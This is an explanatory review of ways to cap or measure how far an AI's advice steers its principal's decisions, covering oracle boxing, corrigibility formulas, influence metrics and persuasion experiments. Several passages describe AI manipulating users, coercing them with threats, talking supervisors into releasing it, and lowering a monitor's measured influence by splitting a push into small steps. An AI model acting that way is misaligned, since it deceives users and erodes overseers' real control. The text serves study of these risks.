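# Limiting how far an AI can steer its principal's decisions: caps on influence and conditions against steering

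## What does it mean to limit an AI's influence on its principal?

Researchers who study how to limit an AI's influence look for rules about how far its outputs may shift a person's decisions and how it may choose those outputs. They doubt that a powerful AI is safe just because it can only give advice. Many people have thought it is, because such an AI cannot sign a contract or move money, and anyone who distrusts its advice can ignore it.

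The belief is clearest in proposals for an "oracle", which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle is appealing because it has no robot arm or bank account. As *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes, it can affect the outside world only through its user.

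An AI that only gives advice can still affect the world when its user acts on that advice. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box around the AI is perfect and considers what the AI could still do through its answers. It might trick or bribe its supervisors into giving it more control, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release much later. The paper also mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out, which worked surprisingly often. These games are thin evidence, since they were role-play with no controls, but they do suggest that being able to refuse an AI's advice protects users less than they feel it does.

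A person's freedom to ignore an AI's advice can protect them less over time, even if the AI never deceives them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. The driver's goals never changed. Oberman argues that safety has to hold over the whole relationship, which being free to ignore the advice in any one exchange does not ensure.

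### Who should stay in charge

An AI's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions it serves and who should keep the final decision. That may be a single user, a company or a government department. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let its principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down, and to help the principal do so. Influence can undermine corrigibility, because an AI that would obey any shutdown order could still make sure, through what it tells its principal, that the principal never gives one.

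The formal right to make a decision is different from *real authority*, which is actual control over it. A person who signs whatever the AI recommends has the formal right but little real authority. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) list what a human overseer needs beyond a nominal place "in the loop": the causal power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for doing so. When the AI is an adviser, the information requirement looks the most fragile, because much of that information may come from the AI itself.

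Control is also a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people hold control at different levels and can lose it at a lower level without necessarily losing it at a higher one. For example, a purchasing manager might no longer really choose suppliers but still decide whether the firm uses the AI at all. The paper also argues that people can lose some degree of control to AI systems far below superintelligence.

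### A manager and two suppliers

Suppose a manager has to choose between two suppliers, A and B, and asks an AI for help. With invented numbers, the manager has a 60% chance of choosing A without the AI's message and an 85% chance after reading it. Because the manager makes this decision only once, the percentages are easier to understand as a hundred managers in the same position: 60 choose A without the message, and 85 choose A with it.

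*Influence* is the difference that an AI's output makes to what the principal decides, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline in this case is no message at all, and the influence is 25 percentage points towards A. (Another baseline, such as an ordinary answer to the same request, could give another figure.)

*Reliance* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In Oberman's model, a person either does what the advice directs or does what they would have done anyway. If the message recommends A, a reliance of 62.5% raises the share of managers who pick A from 60% to 85%, because 62.5% follow the advice and 60% of the remaining 37.5% pick A by themselves. Reliance is much larger than influence here, since most of those who followed the advice would have picked A regardless. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out a third response, in which a manager may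 learn something from the message and form a new plan that the AI never suggested.

You also can't tell from the 25-point figure whether supplier A is the better choice or whether the message is true. Nor can you tell whether the AI chose its words to get A the contract or simply to answer the question.

### Kinds of influence

Influence in this sense includes unintended effects. If the AI lists the suppliers alphabetically and the manager tends to pick whatever comes first, the order of the list has influenced the choice even though nobody planned it.

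*Persuasion* is narrower. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh, as when the AI shows the manager that A delivered late twice last year and B eleven times. A *nudge* changes how the choice is laid out but leaves every option open, as when the AI drafts an order form with A already ticked. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. For example, the AI might invent a deadline so that the manager has no time to call B. *Coercion* forcibly narrows the options, as when the AI threatens to leak the manager's private emails unless A gets the contract.

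These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. Akbulut and colleagues class manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), however, reports that writers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion but have not agreed on a definition. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power distinct from persuasion, coercion and physical force.

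One popular test for manipulation is whether the influence is hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists covertness as one of four features a definition might use, along with incentives, intent and harm. The test catches many cases, but it misses nagging and guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though they are easy to notice.

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. Both descriptions are true, and philosophers still dispute whether a surgeon manipulates patients by picking the first one to get them to agree. A language model that gives advice faces the same choice all the time, because it can nearly always state the same facts in several accurate ways.

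### Why zero is the wrong target

A limit on influence should not require the AI to have none, because a manager who would choose the same supplier whatever the AI wrote has no reason to ask it. Suppose supplier B's factory burned down last night. A good adviser reports the fire, and the share of managers choosing A rises from 60% to nearly 100%. A rule that blocked this report would harm the managers it is meant to protect.

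The same point applies to beliefs and preferences as well as to single decisions. Carroll and colleagues reject treating every significant change from a person's starting state as harm, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, such as becoming better informed by reading the news. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, likewise call influence on preferences natural and expected. They discuss a very cautious criterion from earlier work, which approves an AI's policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction always passes that test, and they expect that applying it in real settings would often mean doing nothing.

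Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make all influence acceptable. Defenders of nudging have argued roughly that because a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, there is no reason to object if the manager deliberately puts the salad there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes has still done something wrong. An AI comparing suppliers A and B has to name one first, but whether it may work out which order makes its principal more likely to choose A, and use that order for that reason, is a separate question.

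### Two safeguards

A *dose limit* caps how far an AI may move its principal's decision, whatever the direction or motive. With a cap of 10 percentage points, the manager's chance of choosing A may rise from 60% to 70% or fall to 50%. The message that raised it to 85% exceeds the cap even if everything in it is true.

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this type on changes in a person's preferences. Their "bounded influence" constraint caps both the total influence over a period (the "influence budget") and the shift at any single step, each measured against a reference policy. The reference depends on the setting. In education, it might be a human tutor.

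An *anti-steering condition* is a rule that the AI's outputs must not be selected for their effect on the principal's decision. Suppose the AI is comparing options A and B for a manager. It could write the comparison in twenty accurate ways and predict, for each version, how many managers would choose A. Under the condition, those predictions must not affect which version is selected. The AI may still prefer one version because it is clearer or answers the question better.

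Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" is an early design of this kind. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when no human reads its answer and an automatic system checks the answer against what later happens. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) argues that this removes the oracle's incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world no longer affects its reward.

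A message can satisfy one safeguard and violate the other. The report of the fire at B's factory satisfies the anti-steering condition if the AI sent it because it was true and relevant, but it exceeds almost any dose limit. If the AI instead searches its twenty accurate versions for the one that sells A best and gains only 3 points, the message stays within a dose limit of 10 but violates the anti-steering condition. Across a thousand managers, those 3 points still amount to thirty extra contracts for A.

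A small simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows that an AI can substantially influence outcomes even when it has no incentive to do so. They trained a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of fictional companies in a world where investors and customers react to published predictions. One company would have earned 6 with no prediction but earned 7.8 after the oracle announced 6, a 30% increase, although the oracle gained nothing from changing the profit.

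Limiting how much an AI can say is different from limiting its influence. The same authors' "low-bandwidth oracle" may choose only from a short list of answers, or even just yes or no, which makes it hard for the AI to smuggle out a dangerous message. But a one-word answer, "A", could still move a trusting manager from 60% to 100%.

"Dose limit" and "anti-steering condition" are not standard terms, and the literature uses various other names. For limits on amount, Oberman uses "influence bound" and "exogenous cap", meaning a cap that the conversation cannot loosen, and also points to "quota rules" in the economics of persuasion. For limits on selection, Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an AI's incentive to influence people from hiding it. One way to hide it is to optimise the AI against a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of the user's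 state. Some authors call those parts the "delicate state", and "path-specific objectives" are a related idea. Carey and Everitt include a "no-undue-influence clause" in their work on AI systems that humans can shut down.

These names refer to limits on different quantities. Kanwal and Tran's budget limits changes in preferences, while Oberman's cap limits reliance. A 25% cap on reliance would let the manager's 60% rise to 70% at most.

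Some experimental evidence supports treating an AI's method of influence separately from its effect. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. The researchers' distinction between "process harm" and "outcome harm" roughly matches the one between an anti-steering condition and a dose limit. But a dose limit counts every shift in the decision, including those that benefit the principal. An anti-steering condition forbids more than manipulation as they define it, because it also rules out an honest, well-argued message if the AI chose it for where it would push the manager.

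## How can the amount of influence be measured?

The figure of 25 percentage points for the manager and the two suppliers depends on three choices: what the AI influenced, which baseline to compare it with, and how to turn the difference into a number. Changing any one of them can change the figure a lot.

### What the AI moves

Decisions are the easiest to measure, because there is a record of whether the manager signed with A or B. To measure a belief, such as how likely the manager thinks A is to deliver on time, a researcher has to ask about it. Values are harder still, because the researcher has to infer from a series of answers and choices how much the manager cares about punctuality compared with price. Measuring reliance requires comparing the AI's advice with what the manager did and estimating how often the two would have matched without the advice.

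These quantities don't always change together. A manager who is nearly indifferent may switch suppliers after a tiny change in belief, while one whose firm has a long contract with B may become convinced that A is better and still buy from B. A change in values can matter more than either, because a manager who comes to care more about punctuality will also weigh it more heavily in later purchases. Reliance can grow without changing any decision if the AI keeps recommending what the manager would have picked anyway.

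### From a shift to a number

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. To calculate it, add up the changes in probability for all the options, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the result. For the manager who goes from a 60% to an 85% chance of choosing A, it is

½ × (|0.85 − 0.60| + |0.15 − 0.40|) = 0.25.

A distance of 0.25 between the choices made with and without the message means that, among a hundred managers, the message changed the choice of at least 25. The distance also limits how well an observer could detect the message from its effects. Suppose half of the managers read the message, and an observer sees one manager's choice and guesses whether that manager read it. The observer does best by guessing "yes" after seeing A and "no" after seeing B, which is right 62.5% of the time. With a distance of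 0, any strategy would be right half the time, and with a distance of 1, the best strategy would always be right.

*Relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each choice gives that the message was at work. For the same shift it is

0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.60) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.40) ≈ 0.21 bits.

An observer who watches a series of managers, all of whom have read the message, needs about five decisions on average to gather one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds that they read it. The relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. Measured from 85% back to 60%, it is about 0.26 bits.

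The two measures disagree most about unlikely options. Moving a manager from a 1% to a 26% chance of choosing an obscure third supplier also gives a total variation distance of 0.25, but the relative entropy rises to about 0.91 bits. If the manager would never have chosen that supplier without the AI, the relative entropy is infinite. Relative entropy is therefore useful to someone who worries about an AI talking people into options they would otherwise hardly consider.

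Relative entropy, though, understates influence when it is added up over small steps. Suppose the AI takes the manager from 60% to 85% in five messages of 5 points each, and a monitor measures each step from the one before. The total variation distances add up to 0.25, the same as for a single jump. The relative entropies add up to less than 0.05 bits, under a quarter of the figure for a single jump. If the monitor simply added up relative entropy, an AI could lower its measured influence by moving the manager in smaller steps.

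### One conversation, four baselines

Suppose a hundred managers have used the same AI for a year. Today it sends each of them a comparison of the two suppliers, and 85 choose A. The table gives invented figures for how many would choose A under four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Choose A under the baseline | Total variation distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message today | 60 | 0.25 | 0.21 bits |
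| The managers' own first judgement | 55 | 0.30 | 0.30 bits |
| An ordinary answer to the same request | 80 | 0.05 | 0.01 bits |
| No AI for the whole year | 45 | 0.40 | 0.50 bits |

A dose limit of 10 points would allow the message under the third baseline and block it under the other three.

A researcher can easily compare the message with no message by withholding it from some managers at random. But this baseline counts every useful fact as influence, including the news that B's factory has burned down. The baseline is also ambiguous, because without an answer one manager might phone a colleague and another might ask a different AI.

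The first judgement has the advantage that a researcher can record it for each manager. A manager who wrote "B" before reading the message and signed with A afterwards has visibly switched. But some managers would have switched without the message. In the table, 55 managers lean towards A at first and 60 would choose it after more thought without the message, so 5 of the 30 points don't come from the AI. Asking for a first judgement may also make managers stick to it, which would reduce the influence being measured.

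An ordinary answer is a better comparison for a single message. Any competent answer would mention the fire, so the score mostly reflects what this particular answer added. Someone still has to decide what counts as ordinary. If the developer uses an earlier model's answers as the standard and that model already favoured A, its slant becomes part of the baseline and goes undetected.

The last baseline is how people would have changed without the AI. In the table, a year of the AI's answers has taught the managers to care more about punctuality, which favours A. That change is part of the baseline if only today's message is left out, but it counts as influence if the AI is left out for the whole year, and the distance then rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate such "natural shifts", including work by Farquhar and co-authors that lets a designer specify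 a natural distribution for the parts of a person's state that the AI should have no incentive to change. This baseline seems the most suitable for values, which change slowly, but it is the hardest to observe. Once most managers use an AI, those who don't may differ from the rest in other ways too.

### Harms's formula for corrigibility

The choice of baseline causes trouble in one of the few attempts to write down corrigibility as a formula. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower their human principals to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms had sketched a mathematical version of that goal in 2024, with a warning that it was certainly wrong in places:

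corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, its complete rule for how to act, and π₀ is the "null policy" of doing nothing. V is the principal's values. The first factor, empowerment, is how much more power the principal has under the AI's policy than under the null policy. The second factor compares the probability distributions of the principal's values under the two policies. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

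Harms explains power with a queen, Alice, who gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time, and her clumsy servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 on average. Harms subtracts 13.3, the average she would get if her orders came from randomly drawn tastes, so her power is about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to almost 57. If they instead read her body language and bring her favourite food whatever she orders, she eats pizza every day, but her power falls to zero. Her orders no longer make any difference, so she has lost real authority over dinner.

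An AI that maximised only Alice's power would change what she wants if that made her more powerful. Harms added the similarity term to discourage this.

One version he suggested is the exponential of minus the relative entropy. Suppose the AI's policy raises the chance that a manager puts punctuality before price from 60% to 85%. The relative entropy is again about 0.21 bits, the similarity is about 0.86, and the AI's score falls by 14%. The term therefore penalizes changing values but sets no hard cap. The AI's score still rises overall if the same policy increases the manager's empowerment by more than about 16%. If the AI could triple that empowerment, its score would rise even if it halved the similarity.

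The formula treats changing someone's values and steering their decisions as separate problems. The similarity term applies only to values. One reader asked why the AI wouldn't leave Alice's values alone and push her into ordering whatever was easiest to provide. Harms replied that the power term covers this case, because Alice has no power if she orders pizza regardless of what she wants.

### What the null policy gets wrong

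Harms himself raised the first objection to the similarity term. It discourages the AI from helping people change their values in ways they would later be glad of, even by talking about the history of philosophy. A student who asks for a philosophy lesson would ideally come away with some new views, but under the formula, each new view that touches the student's values lowers the AI's score.

A second problem, which a reader pointed out, is that the term also stops the AI from defending its principal against manipulation by others. Suppose a salesman would talk the manager into caring only about price if the AI did nothing. In the baseline, then, the manager cares only about price, so an AI that warns the manager moves the manager's values away from the baseline and loses score. The reader suspected that this would hold even if the manager had asked for the warning.

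Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The AI could not even give its principal general protection, such as a fortress to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, the AI might itself manipulate the principal to reproduce what the outsiders would have done.

The reader also asked what the world would look like if the AI really did nothing. One disturbing answer, which Harms had already found, is that the principal would probably switch off the inactive AI and build another, which might change the principal's values over many years. The existing AI would then have a reason to make the same changes to those values that its imaginary successor would have made.

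He fixed this by confining the counterfactual to a single moment. In his version, the AI has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute, and otherwise acts normally. The baseline is the values the principal would have if the AI froze now, with everything it had done before left in place. If the AI has already built the fortress, a one-minute freeze doesn't bring it down, and the principal's values stay nearly the same whether or not the AI freezes. The AI can therefore provide this kind of defence without much penalty.

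This removes much of the strangeness, but it makes slow influence hard to detect. Each minute's comparison starts from a principal whom the AI has already influenced, so a change that takes a year may look negligible in every minute. Relative entropy makes this worse because it shrinks small steps so much. The repair also gives the AI no way to tell a good philosophy lesson from gradual indoctrination at the same speed.

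More broadly, the reader objected that corrigibility had seemed attractive because designers would not have to understand human values, but Harms's formula brought that problem back. Harms conceded that an AI following the formula would have to develop at least a rough understanding of its principal's values to avoid disrupting them, but said its designers would not have to supply one in advance. He also advised against training an AI on the formula and trusted carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour more. The reader doubted this approach too, because such examples could mix several ideas of manipulation and the AI might learn any one of them by chance.

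In 2025 Harms withdrew the formula because of a mistake in the power term. The term defines power as a difference between two quantities, and an AI can increase that difference by making the subtracted part worse. The subtracted part describes cases in which a person's actions match their values, as they normally do. A powerful AI could therefore score well by obeying people in the rare cases where their actions and values don't match and ruining the world in all the others.

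He considered two patches. The first dropped the subtracted part, which would remove that incentive, but the AI might then gather power for itself while the principal's instructions were unclear. The second added another layer of imagined values but kept the minus sign that caused the problem. Neither satisfied him, and he recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary example, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising goal. He admitted that few people had checked the mathematics and that no other researcher who read it seemed to have noticed the mistake. The similarity term has separate problems, which his withdrawal does not solve.

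### Estimating shifts in preferences

Researchers had already tried to measure changes in preferences in a narrower setting, recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and co-authors, presents a way to do this before anyone deploys the system. The method learns from data how people's preferences change in response to what they see. It then predicts how a new recommender would shift them, compares the prediction with shifts that the designers regard as safe, and penalises the recommender during training if the two differ too much.

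The researchers used more than one reference point for safety, including the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have after random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. The estimated scores also correlated strongly with the true ones and ranked the systems correctly, which is enough for a developer choosing between two recommenders.

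True scores were available only because the users were simulated. With real people, nobody can look up a preference to check the estimate. The researchers argue that a model which predicts behaviour well deserves some confidence. That seems reasonable, but two models can predict the same clicks from different preferences. The method also needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. A designer could avoid that assumption by measuring behaviour alone, but would then not know whether someone watches more cookery videos because they have come to love cooking or because the recommender shows little else.

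A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that real systems were still hard to test. Outside researchers usually need the owner's permission to study a deployed recommender, and owners rarely give it because the results could damage their reputation. Researchers often have better access to language models, but in 2023 they had no widely accepted way to demonstrate manipulation by one. Kanwal and Tran still use the idea of measuring change against a reference for their influence budget.

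### What a live system can observe

Of the four baselines in the table, a live system can record only the first judgement for the same person who later reads the message. The others describe choices that this person never made. If a manager read the message and chose A, no later observation can show whether they would have chosen A without it.

Researchers avoid this problem by comparing groups. They send the message to randomly chosen managers, give the others the baseline, and subtract the baseline group's average from the message group's. For the supplier figures, a hundred managers in each group would give an estimate of 25 points with a margin of error of about 12, which is too imprecise for checking many caps. With a thousand in each group, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

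Testing more managers would not show whose decisions the message changed. If 60 in 100 managers choose A without the message and 85 in 100 choose A with it, the message may have moved 25 managers from B to A and changed no other decisions. Or it may have moved 40 from B to A and 15 from A to B, which would mean it changed 55 decisions but produced the same averages.

An average can even hide influence completely. Suppose 50 out of 100 managers would choose A without the message, and the message reverses every manager's choice. Fifty still choose A, so both distances are zero. An AI that adapts its answers to each reader could produce a less extreme version of this by pushing some managers towards A and others towards B. Separate averages for new and experienced managers might reveal the pattern if the AI tends to push the two groups in different directions.

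To apply a cap to an individual manager, a system would need a model that predicts what that manager would have chosen under the baseline. The system's developer can test the model on groups that received the baseline, but can never check its prediction for this manager, who did not.

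## How much do today's AI systems move people's decisions?

Researchers have run group comparisons of this kind with several AI systems. In some of them, the AI shifted choices about as much as the invented message about suppliers A and B did, or more. It is less clear how far the results apply outside experiments, because the stakes were small and most participants talked to the AI for only a few minutes.

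### Choosing between two funds

The experiment closest to the supplier example is about investing. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual funds that track the same index but charge different fees. Each fund takes one fee from every payment and another from the final value. An investor who pays in the same amount each time ends up with

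(payment − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth.

Market growth is the same for both funds, so for a given payment there is a right choice whatever the market does. Suppose fund A takes 1 from each payment and 10% of the final value, while fund B takes 5 and 4%. Before growth, someone who pays in 20 keeps 17.1 in fund A and 14.4 in fund B. Someone who pays in 100 keeps 89.1 in A and 91.2 in B. With these invented fees, A is better for any payment below 65, but few people would see that at a glance.

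A random draw decided whether the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, would promote the better or the worse fund. Investors were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it than when they got no advice, and 29.3 points less likely when it promoted the worse one. Changing the chatbot's instructions therefore shifted the share who chose the better fund by about 53 points.

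In one version of the experiment, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and another participant, who played the bank, earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Telling investors about this conflict of interest barely changed how often they followed the chatbot's advice.

Greubel and colleagues also paid human advisers a commission for steering investors to one of the funds. The bank's chatbot raised the share of good choices by 9.9 points more than these advisers did when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when it promoted the worse one. The advisers were ordinary participants. People who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence, but still less than the chatbot.

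It isn't clear what caused the gap between the chatbot and the human advisers. They exchanged similar numbers of messages and used similar arguments, although the chatbot wrote more. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and its ratings accounted for much of the gap. But the same model had written the chatbot's side of the conversations and may have rated its own style more highly.

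None of the main groups talked to a chatbot that was free to recommend whichever fund it judged better. The experiment therefore shows how much a chatbot with a set goal changes people's choices compared with no advice, not compared with an ordinary chatbot answer.

### Hidden aims and psychological tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did use something like an ordinary answer as their baseline. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to help the user. The manipulative agent secretly promoted a harmful option. The third agent had the same kind of hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency. Participants were given hypothetical scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful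 ones.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that had tactics and 28.3% with the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

The odds of a harmful switch are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. These percentages give odds ratios against the neutral agent of about 4.0 and 3.7 in the financial scenarios and 5.0 and 4.8 in the emotional ones. The financial figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's abstract gives different percentages, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would lower the first odds ratio from 4.0 to 3.0.

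Part of the gap comes from the neutral agent's help. In the financial scenarios, participants who talked to it switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for the other two agents. The experiment had no group without an AI, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from the manipulative agents' harm and how much from the neutral agent's help.

The psychological tactics brought no clear gain, though with only about forty people per agent in each type of scenario, the experiment could have missed a modest one. With the tactics, participants' ratings of the options shifted more in the financial scenarios but less in the emotional ones. The tactics may also have made users more suspicious of the agent. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of the plain manipulative agent's users. Most users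 of each agent still called it helpful.

A filter for guilt trips and false urgency would therefore have missed much of the harm in this experiment. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found an inconsistent link between such tactics and their effect.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro against a stricter baseline. Some participants chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over information cards. The cards favoured one side, as the model did, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted information. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

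Afterwards, participants could commit to an action in principle and then commit money to it. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed significantly between public policy, finance and health, and between the United States, the United Kingdom and India. A cap based on British data about public policy could be badly wrong for Indian users asking about health.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

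*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI that argued for the statement, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

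The AI raised agreement by about 13 to 14 points more than the control conversation did. The humans had less effect, even though some were champion debaters who had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Persuader | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
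| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The table's last row is the most useful for designing a cap. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and had it write messages about as long as the debaters', its effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters.

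Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the AI's lead. The restriction cut claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted the effect closely, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

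These points measure agreement, so a 13-point effect doesn't mean that 13 more people in 100 would vote differently. The researchers also counted people who switched from opposing the statement to supporting it, which is closer to measuring a decision. Of the initial opponents who talked to an AI, 48% switched, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

A separate experiment measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

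Most of the effect on attitudes did not last. The researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

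### Five strengths of friendliness

These experiments all compare an AI's influence with a baseline, but they don't show how the effect grows as the AI pushes harder. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a dose-response experiment. The researchers varied how strongly an AI tried to build a relationship with its user, for example through humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and claims about its own life.

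To control the strength, they used a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that they multiplied by a factor, λ, and added to the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model as it processed text. At λ = 0 the model behaved normally. It became increasingly warm and personal at 0.5 and 1, and increasingly cold and formal at −0.5 and −1. In a test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, while the coherence of the answers stayed about the same.

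An instruction to be friendly would have been less reliable than steering, because users can get a model to drop it. When the researchers simulated users who asked the AI to change its style, models with written instructions changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults. Each talked to one of the five versions about either emotional topics or government policy for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

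| Outcome | Warm minus cold (points) | As warmth increased |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Rose, then fell |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Rose, then fell |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 | Rose steadily |

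Most of the effects peaked at a dose of λ = 0.5 and were weaker at 1, where the AI's displays of emotion may have put people off. The study tested only five versions, so the real peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models from various developers and estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at about λ = 0.28, not far below the peak.

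In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones on how engaging they were, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose in all groups, and faster among people with a warm AI, although most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

About 23% of participants came to like their AI less over the month while feeling sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one for every 11 if people also discuss emotional topics instead of policy.

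At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study.

Reliance increased only slightly with warmth, by 2.7 points. The topic mattered more, as people who discussed emotional problems scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Participants only rated how far they agreed that they wished they could discuss decisions with the AI between sessions, and that they had acted on its advice or used its information, so these scores don't measure reliance in Oberman's sense.

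The trial therefore measures attachment much better than it measures influence on decisions. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus, but Kirk and colleagues have kept those results for a separate paper. Until they publish it, readers can't tell whether the AI that people were sorriest to leave also changed their choices the most.

Other multi-week trials found small effects on where people turn for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared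 early, lasted throughout the trial, and seemed to come from feeling understood rather than more certain.

*Tailored to you* (2026) likewise found that how useful and close an AI felt to people depended more on sustained use than on whether it adapted to them. But how receptive they were to its advice varied with the type of personalisation.

### Patterns in real conversations

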